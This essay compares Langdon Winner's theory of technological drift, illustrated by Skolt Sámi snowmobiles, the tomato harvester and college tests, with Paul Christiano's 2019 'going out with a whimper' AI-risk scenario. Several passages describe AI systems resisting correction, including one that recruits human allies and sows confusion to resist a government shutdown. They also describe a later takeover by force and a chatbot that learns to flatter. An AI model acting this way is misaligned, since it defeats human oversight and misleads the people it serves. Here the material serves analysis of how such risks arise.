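# Langdon Winner's technological drift and the 2019 "going out with a whimper" scenario

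## Two accounts of losing control with no one to blame

Technological drift is a term from political theory. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, used it for technical change whose accumulated, unanticipated effects carry a society where no one decided to go. In March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future that sounds rather like it. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) has two halves. In the half he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people extremely good at achieving whatever they can measure, measurable goals crowd out the goals people actually have, and eventually human intentions no longer steer society. That half is the 2019 scenario. (The other half, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves.)

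In both accounts, people can lose control of the future without a villain, while most of them do their jobs reasonably. Afterwards, it would be hard to find the decision that caused the loss.

### Winner against the neutral tool

Winner, an American political theorist, studied at Berkeley in the 1960s. In his preface he traces the book to a speech he heard there in December 1964, when a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urged the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. The MIT Press published the book in 1977. Winner thanks MIT colleagues for their comments, including Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of AI. Winner later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and in 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its career award (Gallagher 2020, *Langdon Winner Awarded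 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*).

A reader today might expect a book called *Autonomous Technology* to be about self-driving cars. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann notes that debates about autonomous vehicles concern who bears responsibility, while Winner asked how the technical world people are born into narrows their freedom. Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for every claim that technology has slipped out of human control. He thought the claim bizarre on its face, and wanted to know why so many intelligent people, including Thoreau and Heisenberg, had been drawn to it.

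His answer was that they had noticed flaws in three ordinary beliefs: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they control it, and that technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on its use. He calls these beliefs reasonable, then challenges them. Most people understand only a small part of the technical systems they depend on, and must call a specialist when one breaks. Weapons systems and freeways grow with a momentum that makes talk of controlled use sound absurd. The belief in neutral tools matters most for drift, because people who hold it don't question a machine until somebody misuses it. Winner replies that a technology favours some ends and hinders others, whoever is using it. He remarks that nobody would say industrial machinery was neutral towards the ideals of medieval society.

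Winner did not end the belief that technology is neutral. Ball (2026), in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, calls it "disturbingly resilient" and finds it even in the phrase "dual use", which implies that we simply choose between good and bad purposes.

Winner recognized that an account without a culprit can also excuse the people responsible. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner finds the plea intelligible but unjustifiable. He also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of a Frankenstein weapons system discourages people from doing anything about it. Winner concedes that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his own approach is one-sided. He keeps it because the more obvious ways of talking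 about politics tend to miss some important questions about technology. That is a fair defence, but anyone who borrows the idea still has to check in each case whether somebody did in fact decide.

### Christiano against the malicious machine

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He has since run the US government's AI Safety Institute and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, according to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He published the 2019 essay on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Most readers there already took the danger of AI seriously, and he wanted to change how they pictured it.

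That picture was of a "powerful, malicious AI system" that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. Winner had set aside much the same picture four decades earlier. He discusses the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes over and has its inventor locked up, and he reads such stories as symbols. In his view, the strange life in the machine is human life that people have handed over to it, and vulgar science fiction makes the mistake of supposing that this life arose by itself. Christiano objected to the picture because he thought it was probably not how things would go wrong.

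Christiano's alternative starts with an election. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, since it can soon see whether he has been persuaded. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick result to learn from, so someone has to understand the question. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of work.

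In replies to comments, he explained that he had chosen an undramatic, "business as usual" version of failure so that readers could separate their doubts about whether any risk exists from their doubts about aggravating factors such as war or very sudden progress. He also thought that killer robots made the problem look too easy. In his view, an objective that keeps an AI system from killing people was fairly achievable but beside the point.

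Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected that readers would conclude that no robot armies ever appear, and cited a Vox article whose writer seemed to have done so. Christiano conceded that a takeover by force would follow, perhaps within a year or so, and that the whimper half was misleading about how long the slow phase might last. He had focused on that phase because he thought it was the last time anyone could still do something. He added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

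Christiano has since become more worried, and about a faster loss of control. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. Two months later he told Patel that the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%. In lectures in Toronto that November, he described an AI system that recruits human allies and spreads confusion while a government tries to shut it down, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This is much closer to the image he set aside in 2019. But he wrote then that with fast enough progress his expectations would "look more like the caricature", so his view has changed largely in the speed he expects. The 2019 scenario is worth studying because its mechanism could operate whether or not Christiano still thinks it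 the most likely outcome.

### Side effects, stand-ins and aims

An unintended consequence is an effect of an action that was not part of its purpose. If a town builds a bypass to clear traffic from its main street and the shops there lose half their customers, that loss is unintended even if the council foresaw it. The sociologist Robert Merton used the narrower word "unanticipated" in his classic 1936 paper on the subject, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. The distinction matters because Winner thought anybody could have foreseen and limited many of the ills that people call unintended consequences, such as the rising noise of cities.

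Merton gave several reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. They may be ignorant of them because too many things interact and chance plays a part. They may also make errors, especially by assuming that what worked before will work again, as when a council builds a bypass because one helped the next town. Some want the immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A mayor who needs a traffic jam gone by the election may not commission a study of how a bypass would affect shop takings. Others act on values that make consequences seem irrelevant. Merton's example was the Protestant devotion to work and thrift, which produced the wealth that weakened that devotion. Finally, a public forecast can prevent what it predicts. If the council announces that the shops will close, the shopkeepers may organise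 and keep them open.

The hurried mayor comes closest to what worried Christiano. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of something they value but find hard to measure. Pursuing one makes the mayor's neglect permanent, because the mayor always overlooks whatever the number leaves out. Diners, for example, treat a restaurant's average star rating as a proxy for good cooking. This works tolerably until owners learn that diners choose by the stars. Then some owners offer a free dessert for a five-star review, others write the reviews themselves, and the rating becomes a worse guide to the food. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities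 used them for control.

According to Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Suppose a health ministry judges hospitals by how long patients wait after they enter the emergency department. A hospital can improve its figure by leaving patients outside in the ambulance until a doctor is free, but the ambulance then cannot go to anyone else.

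How bad this gets depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process searches for and selects whatever scores best on a given measure. A restaurant owner who tries two dessert offers and keeps the better one applies a little pressure. A booking company that tests fifty thousand messages a night and keeps whichever brings in the most five-star reviews applies much more, and will find tricks that no owner would have thought of. Christiano mentions neither Goodhart nor Campbell in the 2019 post, although a commenter on it described machine-learning systems that fail slowly, "by goodhearting some performance measure".

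An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. It can still make mistakes, like an assistant who misreads the timetable and books a traveller on the wrong train. An assistant who books the most expensive ticket to earn a commission is not aligned with the traveller, even if the train arrives on time. Christiano used the phrase "intent alignment" in 2019 without defining it. Patel describes the goal as a system that "does what we ask the way we mean it".

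This leaves open whose intent counts. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggested that AI-powered propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed that as a separate problem from intent alignment, though one that well-aligned systems might help to solve. Wei Dai replied that it looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one can measure. He seems to be right. A propaganda system may do exactly what its operator wants while wrecking everyone else's judgement, so at least some of the 2019 scenario could happen with systems perfectly aligned with their operators.

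### How alike are they?

Winner wrote forty-two years before Christiano, but he can safely be called a forerunner only in the sense that their arguments are similar. Christiano names no critic of technology, and the one person he thanks is Wei Dai, for sharpening an example. He remarks in parentheses that "None of the concerns in this post are novel", but doesn't say where he had met them before.

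Merton called one way that authors lose credit for their ideas "obliteration by incorporation". As Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, a field absorbs an idea so completely that people keep using it but stop citing whoever first formulated it. Winner's worry may have reached AI researchers this way, or they may just as well have arrived at it themselves by watching software exploit badly chosen scores. Nothing in either work settles the matter. The worry long predates Winner in any case. Merton opened his 1936 paper by observing that virtually everyone in the history of social thought had touched on the problem, and Winner finds it in a poem by Solon of Athens, who warned that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun.

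AI may add a directed pressure that Winner's technological drift lacked. In drift, no one wants the side effects and no process selects them, so they need not have much in common. A process that searches for high scores does select, so its failures should consistently lean towards whatever raises the score, and should get worse as the search gets stronger. One can look for that pattern in a news feed, or in a chatbot that has learned to flatter. But profits and exam results pulled people towards measurable goals long before machine learning, which makes it harder to argue that the pressure is new. Christiano himself says that AI will amplify dynamics that already favour such goals, and that in the short term the result may not look so different from corporate lobbying. AI may only strengthen an old pressure, though that could be enough for people to lose control.

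Neither Winner nor Christiano was hopeful that institutions could correct these processes, though for different reasons. Winner mocked the idea that more data, more studies and a few adjustments to the machinery of government would solve the problem, and in his Bernal Prize lecture, *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), he complained that scholars still warn of problems only after they are entrenched. Christiano supposed that people would notice broken proxies and fix them, and that this would work for a while, until the fixes became too complicated for human reasoning and the systems that needed fixing resisted. This leads to lock-in, a state that people can no longer correct even when they want to. An institution that is merely late can learn to start earlier, but one that meets stronger resistance with every repair is in much worse trouble. It therefore matters whether the US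 Congress, Facebook and OpenAI, which have each had to deal with a problem of this kind, were late or outmatched.

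## Snowmobiles and reindeer herders: Winner's account of technological drift

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner leads up to the idea of technological drift with the example of the snowmobile. He took it from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in the far north of Finland. (Both men call them Lapps, as many outsiders then did.) In the 1960s the Skolts bought snowmobiles to make herding easier, and within ten years most of them were no longer herders. Winner thought the story in many ways reflected the whole industrial revolution in miniature.

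Pelto first lived among the Skolts of Sevettijärvi in 1958, before anyone there had a snowmobile, and he kept returning over the next decade, so he could compare the same community before and after. Everett Rogers (1983) summarised his figures in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a textbook on how new tools and ideas spread.

### Ten years at Sevettijärvi

Before the snowmobile, the Skolts ate reindeer meat, travelled by reindeer sled and wore reindeer hide. Families owned roughly equal numbers of animals. A child received one reindeer for a first tooth and another on a name day, and a couple received more at their wedding, so each new household began with a small herd. In winter the herdsmen stayed close to the animals, which kept the herds fairly tame.

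In late 1961 a dealer's model of the Ski-Doo, a Canadian snowmobile, went on show in Rovaniemi, the capital of Finnish Lapland. A schoolteacher bought it for recreation and found it also good for hauling wood. According to Rogers, herders brought two snowmobiles to Sevettijärvi in the winter of 1962–63. They added three the next winter, then five, eight and sixteen, and by 1971 almost all of the 72 households had at least one. Snowmobiles appealed to herders because they cut the round trip to the shops in Norway from three days by reindeer sled to five hours.

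Winner explains that snowmobiles gathered reindeer so quickly that the men no longer had to spend the winter with the herds. Left alone, the animals went half wild, and then only an organised group of snowmobiles could round them up. The herds also produced fewer calves, possibly because the chase put a strain on pregnant females. A snowmobile cost about $1,000, and fuel and repairs came to about $425 a year, which was a great deal for people who lived mostly on what they herded and caught. Many paid by slaughtering reindeer and selling the meat, so a family could lose its herd after buying a snowmobile to look after it.

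By 1971 the average household had 12 reindeer, down from 52. About two-thirds of households had given up herding, and most of them could not find other work. One family, which had bought its snowmobile fairly early, owned a third of all the reindeer in the community. If the average covers all 72 households, there were about 860 animals, and that family had nearly 290. The other 23 or so families still herding would have had about 25 each, about half of what an ordinary family used to own, so even most of those who kept up with the change had lost by it.

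The snowmobile was probably not the only cause. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, mention that several hundred reindeer starved in the neighbouring district of Kaldoaivi in the spring of 1968, after extreme weather. Such weather would kill reindeer whether their owners used snowmobiles or skis.

The herds later grew again. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, listed the 41 households that were herding at Sevettijärvi in 2002 by the size of their herds. Together they must have owned at least 3,300 reindeer, several times the 1971 total if the two counts cover the same community. But equality did not return: two households had more than 400 reindeer each, and 18 had fewer than 80. The whole community had lived at least partly from reindeer in 1951, but only a quarter did by 2002.

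Itkonen blames both the snowmobile and the state for this. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to subsidise large herds and gave nothing to owners of fewer than 80 reindeer, because it wanted to concentrate ownership. Drift is the wrong word for this later part of the story, because it was deliberate policy.

### Choosing a machine without choosing its effects

Winner grants that from one point of view the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing. They wanted to herd faster, and the snowmobile let them. From another point of view, he writes, "they never knew what hit them". They had not chosen to become a society of rich and poor, or one in which a herdsman could be unemployed, a role that their traditional culture did not have. They chose to buy a machine, and then they adapted to the conditions that all the purchases together had created. Some of the adapting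 was in what they wanted. Families came to need washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and whether they got them depended largely on how well they had managed the change to snowmobiles. (Winner has a separate term, reverse adaptation, for the way people adjust their ends to suit the means available.)

Winner makes the same point about oil tankers. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his engineers decided how to build them. But if a badly built tanker breaks up and its oil washes onto a beach, it would be odd to tell the people who live there that "we" chose the ship's design, the structure of Onassis's company and the wreck. "We do not remember having been consulted," Winner remarks. Part of his point is that a few people make choices that bind many others, but he also thinks that thousands of partial adjustments add up to results that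 not even those few people chose.

The Skolts loved their reindeer, but they did not stop the spread of the snowmobile once they saw what it was doing. According to Rogers, Pelto explained this by saying that the community never had a chance to discuss the likely results and decide whether to go on. The Skolts lacked the technical knowledge to foresee those results. They were also very individualistic, and the first buyers, who tended to be younger and richer than average, gained too much for anyone to hold them back.

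This suggests that buying a snowmobile was a free choice mainly for the people who bought early. In Kaldoaivi, four wealthy and influential young herders bought machines in late 1962. According to Müller-Wille and Pelto, their advantage forced the remaining herders either to take on the heavy cost of a snowmobile or to drop out. The last man there to travel by reindeer sled, who was 70, eventually bought a snowmobile too. Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* describes "enormous social pressure" to buy and says herding on skis became increasingly difficult for those who resisted. Each purchase made it harder for the next family to refuse. Winner says little about this in his short retelling, but it supports his case by showing how sensible private decisions can lead to an outcome that nobody is free to decline.

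The herders adopted snowmobiles carefully. The Kaldoaivi district bought two in 1962 so that two of its men could experiment with them, and the neighbouring district hired Kaldoaivi's drivers for a roundup before it bought any. At first the Kaldoaivi herders stopped using dogs to move the animals into the corral. But snowmobiles that came close frightened the herd, so they put men on skis and on foot around the animals for the last stretch, and later they brought back the dogs. Everyone at a roundup could see when the herd wouldn't go into the corral, but they had no way to see there that in ten years' time one family would own a third of the reindeer. Christiano's contrast between winning Bob's vote and helping him to judge Alice depends on the same difference between failures people can see at once and those they can't.

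### From one machine to a whole society

Technological drift involves many technologies, of which the snowmobile is only one. Winner starts by observing that people develop and apply each technology for a narrow range of reasons. The Ski-Doo was a recreational vehicle, and its makers had no reason to consider reindeer herding. The Skolts had to drive it standing up or kneeling to see the ground ahead. Once in use, technologies affect one another in more ways than any person or institution can anticipate, and short of a disaster there is almost no way to control the combined result. People still control their own tools, but this is little comfort, just as it is little comfort to drivers in a traffic jam that each of them is steering well.

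Winner calls this drift rather than determinism because he sees no law pushing society towards a fixed end, only many currents of innovation heading for uncertain destinations. He builds on the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that technological determinism is a problem of particular historical periods, when technical change has broken loose and the means of guiding it are still rudimentary.

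This creates a difficulty for democratic politics. American political scientists such as Robert Dahl described a system in which people recognise their interests, organise around them and bargain with other organised groups. But people cannot organise against a harm they don't yet know about. In 1962 no Skolt could have founded an association of herders ruined by snowmobiles, because none had been ruined yet. By the time people have been harmed, the change has taken hold, and they can only ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits. Winner suggests recognising this belated response as a political practice, alongside pork barrel and log rolling, and calling it "barndoor closure", after closing the barn door when the horses have gone.

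The later history of Sevettijärvi shows that being late is only part of the problem. Itkonen reports that 85% of the herders there objected to the subsidy policy shortly after it was introduced, and the state continued with it. The herders knew their interests and spoke up in time, but they were few and far from the people who made the decision, and their influence shrinks as their numbers fall. Drift may have weakened them earlier by reducing their numbers, but they lost this dispute because they lacked power.

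Whether anyone could have foreseen such effects is a separate question. Winner points out that writers on politics have always known that people lose control of the actions they take. Besides Solon, he cites the Stoics, who thought a person could control little except his own soul, and Machiavelli, who compared fortune to a river in flood. His most useful source is the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that other people always react to an action and that each reaction starts something new. The consequences therefore have no natural limit, and their meaning becomes clear only when the chain of reactions has ended. Arendt thought that scientists had become the main people who act in this sense in the modern age, since they start processes in nature and society that nobody can predict.

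If this has been true since Solon, it cannot by itself explain why modern societies in particular should be adrift. Winner refers to the growing speed and extent of innovation, but he puts more weight on people's willingness to let the changes continue. Nobody tried to limit even the foreseeable side effects, such as city noise. He calls such unintended consequences "not not intended". For example, a company that starts a delivery service does not intend to fill a quiet street with vans, but it doesn't intend to keep the street quiet either, and its plans include no point at which it would stop.

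Winner overstates a little when he claims that until recently the idea of taking precautions with a new technology was virtually unheard of. By 1977 the United States had for almost forty years required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Still, drugs were an exception. Winner's example of the normal case is television, which children had been watching for almost thirty years before its effects on them became a legitimate question for social science.

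He thinks this neglect is close to a policy. For two hundred years Western societies have known that technology does more than anyone asks of it, and have counted on that. The inventors of the television tube and the magnetic tape recorder had little idea what people would eventually do with them. A government that had insisted on a complete forecast first would have had to do without both. So people expect an innovation to bring unplanned benefits, and they accept the unplanned harms in return. Winner says that society has, in effect, committed itself to following a drift, which it calls progress. He names this "voluntary determinism", meaning that people willingly submit to whatever technology brings, as long as nobody asks too early what that will be.

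The word "voluntary" may fit a manufacturer, who can expect to benefit from surprises, but it hardly fits a Skolt child who receives no name-day reindeer because of what the neighbours bought before she was born. Winner's own remark about not having been consulted is also evidence against the idea that society as a whole has agreed to the bargain. It would be safer to say that some people, usually those with the most to gain, accept it on behalf of everyone else.

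Winner also distinguishes a technology's side effects from its requirements, which he discusses as the "technological imperative". A technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Cars need roads, fuel and mechanics, and each of those needs further things. There was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them. Once people rely on electricity for cooking and heating, they feel that they must build enough power plants, and anyone who disagrees seems mad or malicious. The snowmobile's requirements made the Skolts depend on petrol, spare parts and cash from elsewhere, whereas a reindeer sled had needed only reindeer. Pelto thought that this move from local to outside sources of energy was typical of a whole class of innovations. If people cannot meet a technology's requirements, its effects may not follow. The anthropologist Florian Stammler, in *Mobile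 Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, argues that the snowmobile never had the same revolutionary impact on reindeer herding in the Russian tundra, partly because of the long distances and the difficulty of getting fuel and parts.

### The tomato harvester

Three years after the book, Winner published *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (reprinted in Winner, 1986), which suggests that the idea of unintended consequences is too simple. It argues that technical arrangements can settle political questions, sometimes before anyone has used them. Its best-known example is Robert Moses, who was said to have built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, could not reach his beach park. Later scholars have disputed that story, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The essay also describes how Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago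 reaper factory in the 1880s, at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, but unskilled men could operate them, and McCormick was fighting a union of skilled moulders. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

McCormick meant to do harm. Winner's example at the other end of the scale is the buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life. Hardly anyone had designed them to do that, and the exclusion came mostly from long neglect, so they fit the description "not not intended" very well. Once disabled people had organised and made the problem public, others agreed that justice required a remedy and began to rebuild. This story is more hopeful than the one about barn doors, because the people affected got more than compensation even though they organised decades late.

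The tomato harvester fits neither description. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and fills containers that hold up to 25 tons. It does this in one pass, while crews of pickers used to go through a field three or four times. The machine handles tomatoes roughly, so the researchers also bred hardier varieties, which were less tasty. It lowered the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only very large growers could profit from it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

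Nobody had plotted this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the dispute, specifically cleared the machine's developers of any wish to help big growers take over the industry. But according to Winner, agricultural research at America's public colleges had for decades tended to favour large agribusiness, and the profits and the science reinforced each other. It is wrong to say that someone intended to harm the small growers, but also misleading to call the harm unintended, because the process of development was biased from the start and regularly produced results of this kind. Winner compares it to a stacked deck, which gives some players better hands even if nobody cheats during the game.

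The before-and-after figures cannot show how many small growers would have sold up anyway. Still, the direction of the effect was predictable, unlike that of the snowmobile. The makers of the Ski-Doo did not know that the Skolts would buy it. The California researchers, however, were working for tomato growers, and anyone who knew the price of the machine and the size of a small farm could have worked out which growers would stay in business. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money in this way, the university replied that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with "any potential practical application". This defence is an example of voluntary determinism because it treats a request to consider the consequences as a demand to stop.

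The essay therefore changes Winner's account of drift. In 1977 he described many currents running in different directions, but the harvester belonged to a single current that had run the same way for decades and benefited the same people. The essay also makes it easier to see where somebody could have acted. Winner points to the decision whether to develop a machine at all, and also to later choices about its design. For example, the engineers who added electronic sorters to the harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California agriculture. Such small changes are hard to notice, but a public university could at least have asked about them.

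### Does drift have a direction?

If people adopt each innovation for a narrow advantage, it seems odd to call the whole process undirected. The reindeer, the tomatoes, and Rogers's evidence that innovations usually widen the gap between rich and poor strongly suggest that it has a direction. In one study of 56 coffee growers in Colombia from 1963 to 1970, 17 adopted new varieties of coffee. The adopters' average income rose from 6,700 pesos to 21,000, and everyone else's from 4,500 to 12,000. The adopters then bought land, some of it from the others, and their farms grew from an average of 18.9 acres to 33 while the others' shrank from 8 to 6.4. The researchers found that most of the growing inequality came from the new coffee and not from the adopters' larger farms or better schooling.

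But Rogers also describes a case that went the other way. Among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia, only men owned stone axes, and women and children had to borrow them. Missionaries then handed out steel axes to men, women and children. Young men accepted them more readily than the elders, who distrusted the missionaries. Soon the elders had to borrow axes from women and the young, and they lost much of their standing. The steel axes were as disruptive as the snowmobile, and the Yir Yoront suffered from the change, but it broke up a hierarchy, whereas the snowmobile had created one. The difference was in how people got the tool. The missionaries gave the axes away, but anyone who wanted a snowmobile, a tomato harvester or the fertiliser for the new coffee had to pay for it, so those who already had money got the advantage first. Drift seems to favour the rich when people have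 to buy each new technology, and this is due more to markets than to the machines themselves.

Winner's account should also be able to explain why some side effects are good. People bought snowmobiles to herd reindeer, but Jouni Kitti, in *Reindeer herding of the Finnish Sámi*, credits them with ending hydatid disease among Sámi herders, who had caught it fairly often in the 1950s. The parasite is a tapeworm that lives in the gut of dogs. Reindeer swallow its eggs from dog faeces, a cycle also described in the veterinary review *Zoonotic infections in semi-domesticated Eurasian tundra reindeer (Rangifer tarandus tarandus) in Fennoscandia*, and people can catch it from the dogs by accident. Kitti argues that the cycle broke when snowmobiles replaced herding dogs. He gives no figures, and his argument is weakened by Müller-Wille and Pelto's finding that dogs were still indispensable to Skolt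 herders around 1970. But the mechanism is sound, and having fewer dogs might have been enough to make a difference.

Winner does not deny that some unintended consequences are good. He says people reserve the phrase for the bad ones because the good ones take care of themselves. This explains how people talk, but not why some side effects turn out well. His theory already provides a better explanation. If nobody selects the side effects, there is no reason for them all to be bad, and some will be good by luck. We can't tell from cases like these how often that happens, since anthropologists and critics are more likely to write about a community that a machine has ruined than one it has modestly helped.

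Drift involves selection at every step. A herder compares a snowmobile with a sled and picks the faster one. A tomato grower picks the cheaper way to harvest, and a research station picks projects that growers will use. Each chooses on narrow grounds and ignores everything else, as happens when optimizing for a proxy. But their goals differed. The schoolteacher wanted to go fishing, the herders wanted speed and prestige, and the Finnish state wanted larger herds. Profit comes closest to a common measure, and in California, where cost per ton governed the whole industry, the process was already some way from pure drift. Even there, no one was searching through thousands of possible machines for the one that scored best.

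Because of this, the side effects of drift do not usually help anyone get what they are after. Reindeer ran from the noise of the engine, but the noise was no use to the herders, and a quieter snowmobile would have suited them better. By contrast, when a restaurant gives a free dessert for a five-star review, the bribe itself raises the rating. Once somebody notices a side effect like the noise, an engineer may be able to remove it without making anyone worse off, but removing one like the bribe means accepting a lower score.

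That does not make drift easy to reverse. A family that went back to skis would have fallen behind its neighbours, however noisy the snowmobiles were. By then the reindeer had also gone wild, and herders could catch them only with snowmobiles.

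## College entrance tests: how measurement reshapes goals in Winner's theory

Winner believed that American high schools in the 1970s were changing what they taught in order to raise students' scores on college entrance tests. He discusses the tests in a later chapter of *Autonomous Technology* as an example of what he calls reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In drift, people pursue their own goals and ignore everything else, but in reverse adaptation the goals also change, towards whatever the available methods can deliver and measure. Reverse adaptation is closer than drift to the 2019 scenario.

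### How an end turns into a score

Winner starts with the usual idea of a tool, in which someone has a goal, picks a means of reaching it, and judges the result by that goal. He thinks this is the exception in large technical systems, where hardly anyone follows the whole process from purpose to result. Consumers enjoy the product but had no say in the goals, and workers see only their own stage.

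People who run a technical system have to be quick, accurate and efficient, and they begin to apply the same standards elsewhere. Winner's example is the popularity of speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and more comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and think over what they had read. A reader who is timing herself has no reason to do that, and may come to believe that reading simply means absorbing information quickly. Winner says this spread of technical standards is not inevitable, but he finds it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run.

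To explain how whole institutions come to think this way, Winner turns to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* came out in France in 1954. Ellul used the word "technique" for any method people choose for its efficiency, so it covers advertising and office management as well as machines. In his account, people still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but these ends become abstract and people stop questioning them just as the means become extremely powerful. Since everyone assumes the ends are already known, people argue only about which means work best.

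Winner then continues in his own voice, still explaining Ellul's position. People redefine their ends to fit the means. The wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Anyone who wants these things must also want whatever keeps them running. Winner says that he votes for the whole apparatus of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, each time he switches on his electric typewriter.

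People then measure how well the means are working. Any measurement technique picks up some things and misses others. Winner argues that people and institutions have to adapt to the technique to get a proper evaluation.

Ellul went further and concluded that choice had become automatic. He wrote that a person who always takes the most efficient method is "a device for recording effects and results" rather than someone making a choice, and that a machine could do the same job. Winner calls this one of the most unsettling arguments in Ellul's book. He agrees that human control is increasingly hollow, but he leaves room for other influences, accepting for example that the market has affected what people invent. He also rejects Ellul's prediction that a single all-powerful state would run every technical system, because he thinks several large organisations that had each learned to protect their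 own ends would be strong enough to prevent it.

### The College Board tries an essay

The College Board, a nonprofit formed in 1899 to standardise college admissions, gave the first SAT (Scholastic Aptitude Test) in June 1926 to more than 8,000 candidates, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A century of the SAT* (2026). They had 97 minutes to answer 315 questions, most of them multiple choice. The College Board maintained that nobody could coach students for the test, but by 1938 coaching was a booming business among wealthy families.

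By the 1970s, computers were scoring the answer sheets. Winner points out that such an exam can measure only what a student can express by filling in squares with a pencil over four hours. He says it was not unusual for students in their last year of high school to spend most of their time practising the kinds of question they expected. People had begun to worry that basic writing skills were deteriorating rapidly, simply because the tests did not measure them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were telling it that if the College Board did not require writing, schools would not value writing and teachers would not ask for it. Winner concludes that techniques of measurement become "purely self-fulfilling".

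Winner has rather little evidence for this. He reports a worry about students' writing but no measurement of it, and the official's remark is a prediction. He also doesn't ask whether anything else might have harmed students' writing. But the official's prediction implies a remedy. If schools teach what the College Board tests, the College Board can bring back writing by testing it.

In 2005 the College Board added an essay to the SAT to get more writing into the curriculum. Education Week (2005) found teachers fitting more writing into their lessons, as the Board had hoped, and one English teacher in California expected the essay to be good for the curriculum. The same teachers were also coaching students to write quick, succinct, organised answers to the sort of question they might face. A critic writing in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* complained that college teachers already spent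 much of the first year training students out of the formulaic five-paragraph essay and the belief that a first draft is a final draft. He thought the new essay would encourage both. The College Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for almost everyone in 2021.

The official was therefore right that schools follow the test. But students can't revise an essay they have to write in 25 minutes, and graders with many essays to read need something they can judge quickly. The College Board wanted schools to teach writing, but it could only reward fast writing to a pattern. The new test was a broader proxy than the old one, but it was still a proxy, and teachers adapted to it within months.

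A college that ignores test scores has to rely more on other proxies, which are harder to check. Harvard stopped requiring scores during the pandemic and brought the requirement back in 2024. There are good reasons to distrust the scores. The research group Opportunity Insights found that children of the richest 1% were 13 times likelier than children from low-income families to score 1300 or more on the SAT or the equivalent on its rival, the ACT. But the group's director, the economist Raj Chetty, told the Harvard Gazette that the other proxies, such as recommendation letters, essays and extracurricular activities, are even more prone to such bias.

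### Kentucky and Texas check their gains

Students take the SAT for their own benefit, but from the 1990s American states began to judge schools and teachers by test scores. This allowed a more direct test of Winner's idea, because researchers could compare those scores with results on another exam, usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Nobody's pay depends on NAEP, outsiders give the test, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so schools have little reason to prepare for it and would find it hard to do so.

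Kentucky's 1990 school reform replaced multiple choice with essays, physical tasks and collected classwork to better represent what students could do (Education Week, 1995). Teachers in schools whose results improved could share millions of dollars in bonuses, while schools that did not improve risked sanctions such as outside intervention (Education Week, 1998).

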